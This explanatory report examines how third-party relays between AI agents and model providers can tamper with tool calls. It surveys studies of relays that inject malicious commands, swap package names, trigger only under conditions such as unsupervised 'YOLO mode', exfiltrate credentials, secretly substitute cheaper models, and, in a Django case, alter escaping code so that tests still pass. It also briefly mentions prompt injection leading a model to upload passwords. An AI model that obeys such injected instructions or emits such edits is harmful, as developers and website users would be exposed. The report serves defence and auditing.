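# Proving that an AI agent received the model's unaltered output: signed responses, attested relays and attested inference

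## How a model's answer reaches an agent, and what could be proved about it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model's output to take actions. It sends the model a task, carries out the actions specified in the response, sends back the results, and repeats until a response specifies no more actions. A coding agent, for instance, edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer. The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the agent reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and responses.

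Many agents reach the provider through a relay, a service that decrypts each message and forwards it. Relays are also called routers, gateways, proxies or aggregators. A relay can read and change every message, including the commands that the agent will run, and some operators have done so. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reported that no provider enforced a cryptographic check tying what the agent receives to what the model produced.

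Several methods could supply such a check, though they prove different things. A provider can sign its responses. A client can obtain a proof of what the provider's server sent. The relay or the model can run inside hardware that reports which code it has loaded. A server can also prove mathematically that it ran a particular model.

### One request and its response

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a relay. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway*, the setup requires the relay's web address and a credential that the relay accepts. The developer then asks the agent to make some failing tests pass.

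1. The agent writes a request containing the name of a model, the conversation so far and a list of the tools the model may ask for, among them one that runs shell commands. It opens an encrypted connection to the relay and sends the request.
2. The relay decrypts the request and checks the developer's credential. It picks one of its accounts with a provider and attaches that account's credential.
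3. The relay opens a separate encrypted connection to the provider and sends the request on.
4. The provider decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the response over that second connection.
5. The relay decrypts the response, records how many tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by) it used, encrypts it again and passes it to the agent.
6. The agent decrypts the response and does what it asks.

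The response is JSON, a structured text format. Here is a shortened example in Anthropic's format. The explanatory notes after the slashes are not part of the message.

```
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5",          // a label
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",         // ACTED ON: run the tool, then continue
  "content": [
    { "type": "text",                // prose for the developer
      "text": "The tests need PyYAML, so I'll install it." },
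    { "type": "tool_use",            // ACTED ON: marks a tool call
      "id": "toolu_01",              // matches the result to this call
      "name": "bash",                // ACTED ON: which tool to run
      "input": {
        "command": "pip install pyyaml"   // EXECUTED
      } }
  ]
}
```

The second block is a tool call: the structured part of a response, with a tool's name and its arguments, that the agent's software executes. The model has no access to the developer's machine. As Anthropic's *Bash tool* explains, the application takes the string in the command field and runs it in a shell session that the application owns. The stop reason matters too, because the agent keeps running tools and calling the model for as long as that field reads "tool_use", a loop set out in Anthropic's *How tool use works*. (Some tools, web search among them, run on Anthropic's servers instead, and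 the response then usually reports something that has already happened.)

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Rewriting the Response Path* on this division. They write a response as r = (x, c), where x is the prose that the developer reads and c is the part that determines the agent's next action: tool names, arguments and the stop reason. If someone replaced the package name in the example, the prose would be unchanged and the JSON would still be valid, but the agent would install the other package. If someone added a tool call to a refusal, the agent would act even though the model had refused. For coding agents, the damage can outlast the session because, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out, an edited response can change the code repository as well as the text on the developer's screen.

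After running the command, the agent sends the output back through the same relay. Anthropic's API is stateless, so this request also includes the original messages and the model's response. A relay that altered the command on its way to the agent could therefore restore the original in this request, and the provider's records would show only the command that the model wrote.

### Two encrypted connections with plaintext between them

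Both connections use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published the current specification in July 2026 as *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). The server starts a connection by presenting a certificate, a signed statement that ties its domain name to a public key, and proving that it holds the matching private key. The two machines then agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt everything that follows, so that an eavesdropper on the developer's wireless network, for example, can't read the traffic or change it without the receiver noticing.

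All of this protects one connection between two machines. A relay splits the path into two connections and is a legitimate endpoint of both. The developer entered the relay's address, so the agent checks the relay's certificate, which is genuine. The relay then connects to the provider as an ordinary client and holds the request and the response in its memory as plaintext. Luo and colleagues note that an ordinary man-in-the-middle attacker would have to break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack the network route. The relay doesn't have to do any of these. The developer gave it permission to read the messages, which also let it change them, though nobody decided to allow that.

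Stricter use of TLS does not help, since it would only make the agent more certain that it is talking to the relay. Encrypting the whole message from agent to provider would prevent the relay from reading or altering it, but the relay could then no longer do its job, because it needs to read fields such as the model name.

Even a direct connection can end before it reaches the machine that runs the model. Content delivery networks, load balancers and firewalls also end TLS connections on behalf of the sites behind them, and *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) lists as an open question whether such a connection still counts as end-to-end. A certificate for the provider's domain is therefore evidence that the agent is connected to either the provider or a contractor allowed to answer in its name.

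### Why developers use relays, and how relays form chains

The usual reasons for using a relay are administrative. A company that runs its own relay keeps one credential for its provider account and issues separate ones to its developers, so it can manage access, budgets, usage tracking and audit logs in one place. Anthropic describes this arrangement in its documentation and includes such a gateway in Claude Code. A relay can also offer many providers' models at a single address and switch to another when one fails, without any change to the agent.

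People also use commercial relays for lower prices, easier payment and access to models that are unavailable in their region, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 relays open to individual customers. Price cannot be the whole explanation, because ten of the 20 charged the same as the official APIs or more. Regional access matters a good deal in mainland China, where a network of vendors sells discounted access to American models that are restricted or unavailable there, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which draws on a report by the think tank ChinaTalk.

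The amount of agent traffic that passes through relays is harder to estimate. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, and found 25 agents or chat programs to which a custom address could apply. Of these, 23 accepted the user's own credentials or a custom address. This count measures what the software permits, not how much traffic uses a relay. It also probably overstates how common these options are among agents in general, because the sample includes only applications that already have customers on one relay.

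A request can pass through several relays before it reaches the model. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, retells an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends the traffic through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes it to the company that hosts the model. Chaining relays this way requires no secrecy or special skill. The gateway vendor API7, for example, publishes instructions for forwarding requests from its product to OpenRouter.

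When relays are chained, the developer configures only the first one. Anthropic says that Claude Code treats the configured gateway as the Claude API and cannot detect where the gateway forwards requests. Wu and colleagues observe that when a bad command arrives, the response does not show which intermediary inserted it. An honest relay near the developer will deliver whatever a dishonest relay further up has altered, so vetting the first relay's operator tells the developer little about the rest of the path.

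### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A check that works across the whole path has to travel with the message. Cryptography offers three tools for building one.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A good hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same hash, so comparing hashes is as good as comparing messages. But attaching a hash alone to a response does not protect against a relay, which can change the command, compute the new hash and attach that instead.

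A message authentication code adds a secret key, which the sender and receiver share in advance. The sender combines the key with the message, usually using a hash function, and attaches the result as a tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the tag. Without the key, a relay cannot produce a valid tag for an altered message.

A digital signature is made with a private key, which only the signer holds, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a small example of RSA, one of the older schemes, the provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. If the hash of its response is 4, the provider computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. The agent computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If a relay swaps the package name and the hash becomes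 5, the old signature no longer matches. The correct signature would be 14, and computing it directly requires the secret 7. With numbers this small, anyone could find 14 by trying every possibility, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes that search infeasible.

Anyone who can verify an authentication code can also create one, because both tasks use the same shared key. If a developer shows a colleague a response with a valid authentication code, the colleague cannot tell whether the provider or the developer wrote it. An outsider such as an auditor or a court can check a signature without gaining the ability to forge one. TLS protects its traffic with shared keys, so a saved recording of a TLS session does not prove to anyone else what the server sent.

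In the company arrangement that Anthropic describes, the developer shares one credential with the relay, and the relay shares a different one with the provider. So the developer and provider share no secret, and the relay could forge an authentication code keyed with either credential. A signature from the provider avoids this problem, as long as the developer gets the provider's public key by a route the relay does not control.

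### Five separate claims

The statement "the agent received the model's real output" combines at least five claims, and each can be false while the ones above it are true.

| Claim | How it can fail when the earlier ones hold |
|---|---|
| The bytes were not changed | A relay edits the command in a tool call |
| They came from the named provider | A relay answers with a cheap model of its own, and nobody alters that answer afterwards |
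| They answer the request actually sent | A relay replays a genuine response from yesterday, or deletes an instruction from the request and returns the provider's honest answer to what is left |
| The named model produced them | The provider runs a smaller model under the larger one's name |
| The computation was done correctly | The provider runs the right model with a software fault, or with settings other than those requested |

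The first claim is stricter than necessary. Honest relays often convert one provider's format into another's, which changes the bytes but not the command, so a workable check has to distinguish harmless reformatting from real edits. The third claim requires request binding, in which the signer includes a hash of the client's request in what it signs.

A provider's signature can establish the first three claims, but the fourth still depends on trusting the provider, because the "model" field in the JSON is only a label and the signature is valid even if that label is false. The line between the fourth and fifth claims is partly a matter of definition. Some servers round a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) to save memory, and people must agree on whether the result still counts as the named model before anyone can prove anything about it.

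Wu and colleagues point out that methods for verifying a model's execution do not by themselves protect the answer from changes later on the path. The client would also have to check that the proof refers to the text it received. An enclave is a hardware-isolated region that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read or change. A relay that forwards messages inside an enclave can support the first three claims without any new work by the provider, but it provides no evidence about what happens on the provider's servers.

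None of the five claims implies that the answer is safe or true. Suppose the agent reads a web page containing planted instructions, and the model follows them and writes a command that uploads the developer's passwords. Even if the provider signs the response, the relay delivers it intact, the right model produced it and every calculation was correct, the command would still do harm. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an enclave relay, explicitly leaves out of scope a model that emits a malicious tool call on its own. Anthropic advises developers to run the shell session for its bash tool inside a container or a virtual machine, which limits what any command can reach. Developers need that precaution just as much when they can authenticate every command.

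## What relays have been found to change

Liu and colleagues were the first to search systematically for relays that tamper with commands. They bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. Crosley, working from the full paper, reports that the researchers opened an account with each relay, connected a coding agent running in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and gave it tasks that involved running shell commands, installing packages and editing files. They executed every tool call that came back and watched the sandbox for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it had rewritten a tool call into a command or software dependency that an attacker controlled.

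This procedure can catch an altered command, but it can't detect a relay that only copies a password, because copying doesn't change the response. To detect copying, the researchers passed planted credentials through the relays. These included Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys whose later use could be detected, and the private key to an Ethereum wallet holding less than $50.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
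|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to the emptying of the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional relays behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a ten-request trial would have revealed nothing. The other altered commands only when the project was written in Rust or Go and the agent ran commands without asking for approval, widely known as "YOLO mode".

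Liu and colleagues sort what a malicious relay can do into two basic attacks and two variants of the first:

- Payload injection: the relay rewrites a tool call on its way to the agent and keeps the format valid. It might replace the address of an installer with an attacker's address.
- Secret exfiltration: the relay copies keys, passwords or files out of the traffic and changes nothing.
- Dependency-targeted injection: the relay replaces the name of a legitimate package with a similar name that the attacker has registered. The command still installs from the usual, trusted registry.
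- Conditional delivery: the relay injects only when a trigger matches, such as a particular tool, a keyword, a time window or a number of past requests.

Checking the response cannot prevent a relay from exfiltrating secrets in the request, because the relay reads them before the provider answers.

### How far the marketplace sample reaches

Nine of 428 relays is 2.1%, but that rate can't be generalized to all relays. The sample covers the cheap end of the market and comes mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, account for most of the free relays. The researchers left out company gateways and invitation-only services, and did not test well-known aggregators such as OpenRouter.

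The paid group is also too small to show whether paying makes a relay safer. Even if the 28 paid relays had been chosen at random, one bad relay among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. Nine is the minimum number of bad relays among those tested, because others may have had triggers that the test tasks never set off.

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues studied a different part of the market, 20 relays with English-language sites that took credit cards or PayPal, and confirmed no injection. In two rounds, they asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 for code and setup instructions through these relays. They screened 3,332 responses for lookalike packages, hidden shell commands and suspicious addresses. The automatic screen flagged 91 responses, and they judged all of them harmless.

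The two results are compatible. If 2.1% of relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relay about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also sent only single requests without secrets and never executed a returned command, so their test would not have triggered a relay that injects code only during long or unsupervised agent sessions.

### Leaked keys and weakly protected relays

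A relay that alters nothing itself can still put its customers at risk by sending their traffic through a key or server that someone else controls. Liu and colleagues ran two studies of how this happens.

In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that relay operators use. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with it, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a relay operator, an unrelated person, or someone further along a chain of relays had picked up the key.

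In the second study, researchers set up decoy relays with known weaknesses on 20 web domains and others with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and people later built them into working relay paths that served real agents. About 2 billion tokens and 99 credentials passed through them, in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

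The researchers could change commands that passed through their decoys as well as read them. All 440 sessions were open to command injection, and in 401 of them the agent was already in YOLO mode, so it would have run even a crudely edited command without anyone's approval. The developers could not see that their traffic went on to a decoy.

### What agents do with an altered command

In July 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested what happens after an altered command arrives, using a relay that the researchers built in a laboratory. They recorded genuine model responses to three bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark made from real GitHub issues, then replayed the recordings and inserted one malicious tool call into each run. The 400 calls they wrote fell into four equal groups: running malicious code, writing buggy code, stealing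 private data and attacking the software supply chain.

The researchers inserted the calls in four ways. The simplest replaced the whole response, and the next added the malicious call to the genuine ones. The third also rewrote the explanation to match the new command. The most elaborate generated a new response from the provider's genuine answer while steering the model towards the malicious call. The researchers tested each method on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, with 1,200 injections per combination of method and agent, and the agents blocked none of them.

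Those runs used settings that approve commands automatically, but the more restrictive settings tested gave no better protection. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, so a tool call that the relay adds after the model has answered still runs. Some agents can have a model review each command before running it, but in this experiment the review request went through the same relay. The study did not test settings in which a person approves every step, so it does not show how many altered commands an attentive developer would catch.

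A developer might not notice the injection from the results, either. With Claude Code running on four models, injection lowered the share of tasks solved by between 0.9 and 7.3 percentage points. Extra defences stopped only some of the malicious calls. A list of permitted domains and packages stopped 31% to 44%, depending on the method of insertion, and separate reviewer models that bypassed the relay stopped 39% to 64%.

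### Different models and different answers

Surveys find unexplained differences in answers far more often than they find malicious commands. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to restricted models without documenting where they send the requests. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Among 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used language-model APIs, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the paper was finished.

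Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three popular services using LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. At two services, the answers to requests for GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model with downloadable weights. Substituting cheaper models to save money does not explain every mismatch, because in four of the 11 the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company. LLMmap was right 96% of the time when the researchers tried it on servers whose models they knew.

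A service could pass the fingerprint test and still give less accurate answers. All three services passed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on a set of medical exam questions the model scored about 37% through each of them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The measurements do not show why the scores differed.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, found similar variation among ten commercial relays. They trained a classifier on answers from the official APIs and used it to check which model each relay's answers resembled. Of the nine relays for which they report GPT-5 results, the best matched the official API, with 97% of answers classified as GPT-5. Three scored below 50%, and the lowest scored 13%.

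Wu and colleagues compared relays with the official APIs on 25 factual and reasoning questions per model, asking each question five times. In the first round, their test flagged seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices and two of the ten that did not. With so few relays, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The largest difference was at a cheap relay where Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic's API.

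When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. One relay that charged the official price had matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that Super Bowl LX, played in February 2026, had not happened yet, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. Some of its traffic may have been going to an older model.

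Partial substitution of this kind is hard to detect. In a simulation, the researchers replaced about a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, and their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

### Hidden input, bills and tool permissions

A relay can also change the answers by changing the request. For one short question, Wu and colleagues found that OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens while three relays reported about 4,400. Five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra tokens on identical requests, and all five had given different answers from the official API in both rounds. Hidden instructions added by the relays would explain the extra tokens, although overstated token counts would look the same from outside.

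Instructions alone may shift the scores. In a pilot with the official API, Wu and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to say when it did not know an answer, and it got 6 of 40 questions right. After they removed that instruction, it got 20 right. A poor score through a relay is therefore weak evidence that the relay substituted another model.

Only one of the five relays let the researchers check the account balance, and it had charged for every token it reported, so at least that relay's customers would pay for the extra tokens. Lin and colleagues found that most relays charged what their published prices implied, but one charged 62.8% more.

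Wu and colleagues also checked whether relays respected a setting that forbids tool calls. In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 calls to a harmless placeholder tool despite the setting, 24 of them from a single relay. The official APIs returned none. The relays might have added the calls, or a service further up the path might have ignored the setting. No relay returned forbidden calls in the second round.

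Some relays create tool calls as part of their normal operation. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an API, usually against the provider's terms. On 210 of the 1,588 routes traced, the project's software builds tool calls from the model's ordinary text. The provider sends no tool calls on those routes, so even an honest relay has to determine which text is a command.

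### Flaws in trusted relay software

Companies that run their own relay avoid dishonest operators but still depend on the relay software. LiteLLM, an open-source relay, has about 40,000 stars on GitHub and more than 240 million downloads of its packaged version. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. These versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the machines that installed them.

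Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package because it has the same name as a private one, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* repeats this explanation. Crosley attributes it to a publishing token stolen through an earlier compromise of the security scanner Trivy. The stolen token is the more likely explanation, since publishing a new version under an existing PyPI name requires the owner's access. Liu and colleagues count the incident as payload injection at scale because code inside the relay could have edited every tool call that passed through. However, the damage described in these accounts is theft, and none of them reports a rewritten command.

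LiteLLM itself also had security flaws. Crosley reviewed eleven advisories that a database of Python vulnerabilities added on October 1, 2026, nine of which had been public since June. The most serious for a relay, CVE-2026-84377, appeared in August. It let any logged-in user redirect one of LiteLLM's outgoing requests, with LiteLLM's provider keys included, to a server of their choice. LiteLLM checked for forbidden settings, but its list was incomplete and it did not check inside nested fields. The developers released fixes on August 9, and every final version before then was vulnerable.

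A provider key stolen this way is the kind that Liu and colleagues leaked on purpose. Strangers can run other people's traffic on it, but stealing it does not let the thief edit other customers' responses. Two of the other advisories concern authentication faults, so a company running a LiteLLM version before 1.84.0 could not assume that only people with a LiteLLM account had reached its relay.

Sharing provider keys can expose information even when the software works as designed. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that for 12 of 28 model listings on OpenRouter, one customer could detect that another had already sent a particular prompt.

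## Why checks on the agent's side miss a relay's edits

Software on the developer's machine can inspect each tool call before the agent runs it and block the ones that look dangerous. But this filter can check only the delivered response. If the response contains the command `pip install pyyaml`, the text is the same whether the model wrote it or the relay substituted it for a different command, so the filter cannot determine which happened. Xie and colleagues point out that, for relays in general, an agent cannot tell from the outside whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

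A filter often only needs to judge whether a command is harmful. It should block a command that uploads the developer's passwords, whoever wrote it. Filters fail when the altered command resembles the commands that the agent normally runs, and the relay's operator decides how close the resemblance is. The argument also applies only to single responses. Someone who collects hundreds can look for statistical differences that no single response reveals.

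### Gates, anomaly scores and logs

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that a developer can install without the provider's help. They built a research relay that carries out all their attacks. They tested it with four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, using 1,000 tool-calling requests per attack for each agent. According to Crosley, none of the agents checked whether a response was intact. Injected commands reached the agents in a valid format every time, and swapped package names did so 99.6% of the time. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped some of these commands from running.

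The defences work as follows:

- A policy gate holds a list of permitted domains and packages. It blocks any shell command that downloads from another domain or installs another package.
- Anomaly screening scores each tool call on visible features, such as risky shell patterns and how random the arguments look.
- An append-only log stores each request and response, the relay's address, details of the connection and a hash of the raw response.

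Crosley reports these results from the full paper. The researchers generated the test samples with their own scripts, so the rates do not come from real attacks.

| Defence | Injected commands | Swapped package names | Injection only on a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
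| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The gate got its perfect score only against attackers who did not try to evade it. It missed every sample when the attacker put the malicious file on a permitted domain or had a harmless-looking command run a script already on the machine. Its score against swapped packages also depends on the package list. A gate that checks only domains would let those installs through, because the malicious package comes from the usual registry.

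Anomaly screening produces too many false alarms for the attacks it catches. If a relay alters one command in 10,000, a screen with a 6.7% false-alarm rate would flag about 670 harmless commands and usually the altered one. When the researchers tuned the screen to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 43.5% of injected commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

After an incident, the log shows which sessions went through the relay, but it doesn't block anything. It takes little storage, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The log contains the command that arrived, so finding an edit would require comparing it with the provider's record of the command the model wrote. If the relay uses its own provider account, the developer has no ordinary way to get that record.

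The gate's 100% also contrasts with the 31% to 44% that a similar list achieved in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* The test samples explain much of the difference. Of that study's 400 malicious calls, 123 created or edited files instead of running shell commands, and a bug written into a source file usually contains no domain or package name for the list to check. Of the calls the list blocked, 30% to 44% were legitimate.

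The separate reviewer models in that study varied just as much. Legitimate calls made up 9% to 14% of the calls that the most selective reviewer blocked, and 41% to 53% of those that the least selective blocked. A convincing explanation helped malicious calls get through. One reviewer stopped 64% of them when the relay replaced the whole response with a bare command, but only 40% when the relay blended the call into a newly generated answer. Calls to the tool that edits existing files never triggered a review.

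### One changed line in Django

An edit to source code can do lasting damage without looking like an attack. In May 2026, Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with Claude Code and a real bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The bug was in a filter that joins a list of items into one piece of text. The model fixed it correctly and left a neighbouring function, the escape filter, as it was. The relay then changed one line of the escape filter:

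```
return conditional_escape(value)   # what the model wrote
return mark_safe(value)            # what the agent received
```

The escape filter protects a page from text that visitors submit. If a visitor enters `<b>hello</b>`, the original line turns it into `&lt;b&gt;hello&lt;/b&gt;`, and the browser displays the angle brackets as ordinary characters. The replacement marks the text as already safe, so Django puts the visitor's tags into the page unchanged and the browser shows "hello" in bold.

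A visitor could submit a script in the same way as the harmless bold text, and it would run in the browser of everyone who opened the page, a flaw known as stored cross-site scripting. The new line looks deliberate because both functions belong to Django and the comment describing the filter stayed the same. Claude Code applied the edit, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The researchers got the same outcome with all five models they tried.

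A policy gate would not flag this edit, because the edit downloads and installs nothing. But any test of how the escape filter handles an angle bracket would fail after the change, so the edit goes unnoticed only if the developer relies on tests of the reported bug.

### How often the tests still passed

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on two sets of programming tasks. They used the same five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and sent all traffic through new-api, a relay template common among the free relays that Liu and colleagues tested. Each task had ordinary tests that a developer would see and a hidden check for a security flaw.

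The Django set began with 18 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Twelve had a suitable place for a malicious edit, giving 60 cases across the five models. The other set had 100 problems per model from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. For comparison, the researchers also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that the model reads.

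| Condition | Django: tests passed | Django: security check failed | APPS: tests passed | APPS: security check failed, among solutions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Relay edit | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

(The paper's text puts the first figure at 61.0% instead of 58.1%.)

In the APPS result, the clearer of the two, the relay barely changed how many solutions passed their tests, and nearly every passing solution contained the relay's change. Multiplying the pass rate by the share of passing solutions with the change shows that about 62% of all APPS tasks ended with a solution that passed its tests but contained a hidden flaw.

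The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% for Django as cases in which the public tests still passed, but only 51.7% of the patches passed them. The share that passed the tests and failed the security check must therefore lie between 21% and 52%. The 69.0% also leaves out the six issues where no suitable edit existed. Counting those as failures for the attacker lowers the rate to 46%. With 60 cases and one run of each, chance could move the 69.0% by more than ten points in either direction.

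Luo and colleagues conclude that no signal available to a developer reveals the tampering. They examined test results, the list of changed lines, the execution record and the agent's report, but they didn't show the edits to any developers. A reviewer who knows Django might well question a line that marks a visitor's text as safe.

### Defences designed for prompt injection

Most existing defences for agents target prompt injection, and many rely on the model to refuse harmful instructions. A relay edits the output after the model has finished, so a refusal can't prevent the edit. On the Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of professional agent, Luo and colleagues found that instructions placed directly in the prompt misdirected the five models on 42.6% of tasks, while relay edits did so on 89.1%. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because prompt injection only works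 if the model follows the injected instructions, whereas a relay changes the output directly.

They then tested four defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, office, Slack and travel tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Delimiters mark off untrusted text in the prompt. The "sandwich" method repeats the user's instruction after that text. Known-answer detection gives the model a test question and checks whether hidden instructions have kept it from answering. CaMeL, the most elaborate of the four, has the model write a program for the task and keeps the untrusted data from changing what that program does.

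| Defence | Relay's action succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 87.2% (no attack) |
| Delimiters | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Sandwich | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| Known-answer detection | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL, before the relay adapted | 14.5% | 37.9% |
| CaMeL, after the relay adapted | 50.1% | 37.9% |

All four lowered the relay's success, but they also made the agent less useful. On the Slack tasks, delimiters cut both the relay's success and the completion of the user's own tasks by 43 percentage points. Some of the apparent protection may come from the agent doing less, which gives the relay fewer commands to alter.

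CaMeL initially held the relay's success rate to about 14.8%, the rate that the best prompt injection achieved with no defence. However, the agent completed less than half as many tasks as it did without CaMeL, and none of the travel tasks. One change to the attack then brought the relay's success rate back up to 50.1%. CaMeL trusts the program that the model writes, but that program arrives through the relay, which can alter any part of the response.

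Detectors that examine the delivered code did little better. Luo and colleagues tested them on 353 altered APPS solutions and 58 altered Django patches, allowing each detector to flag up to 5% of unaltered code. The best was a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds hard to predict. It caught 30% of the APPS edits and 9% of the Django edits. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection caught 2% and 9%. Random flagging would catch about 5%, so both detectors were close to useless on Django. A set of policy rules and a filter on tool names caught nothing.

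### Testing which model an endpoint serves

A different group of checks ignores individual commands and tests whether a relay serves the model it advertises. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin treat this as a comparison of two samples in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to the relay and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates a distance between the two sets of answers:

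D = S(official, official) + S(relay, relay) − 2 × S(official, relay)

S is the average similarity of two answers, one drawn from each source in the brackets. A simple measure of similarity is the share of positions at which two answers have the same character. If the relay serves the advertised model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose the average within each source is 0.30 and the average across sources is 0.20. Then D is 0.20, and the auditor calculates how often chance alone would produce a value at least that large. At the usual 5% level, the test wrongly rejects an honest relay about one time in twenty.

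Zhang and colleagues found many mismatched fingerprints in their study of shadow APIs, and used this test as a second check on three of the services. The results broadly agreed with the fingerprints. At one service, for example, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed measurably from the official ones. The researchers caution that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, since the test covers only the questions asked.

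A relay that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes an audit called IRIS that also estimates how many requests a relay diverts. It relies on language models being bad at randomness in ways that differ from model to model.

1. The auditor asks the official model and several possible substitutes for short random strings, such as eight digits.
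2. A program turns each reply into 179 numbers, which describe features such as how often each symbol appears and how long the runs of repeated symbols are. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that a reply came from the official model.
3. The auditor chooses a threshold beyond which a reply counts as untypical of the official model, and calculates how many queries the audit needs.
4. The auditor sends that number of queries to the relay and counts the untypical replies.

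If the official model almost never gives an untypical reply, the number of queries needed is about

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

where ε is the share of requests that the relay diverts, q is the share of the substitute's replies that are untypical, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. If the relay diverts 20% of requests, half of the substitute's replies are untypical and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a miss, then m is 3.0 / (0.2 × 0.5), or about 30 queries. When the two models give similar replies, the number grows with 1/ε² instead, so halving the diverted share makes the audit four times as long.

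The researchers tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, mixing real replies to imitate a relay that diverts 30% of its traffic. With 80 queries, the audit detected the mixture 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest cases. The detection rate covers 218 of 272 pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 because the models, which were often closely related, were too hard to tell apart.

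An alarm from IRIS does not prove dishonesty, either. The audit distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same open-weight model. The researchers attribute the differences to how the companies compress the model and to the low-level code that runs it.

### Faking a model's fingerprint

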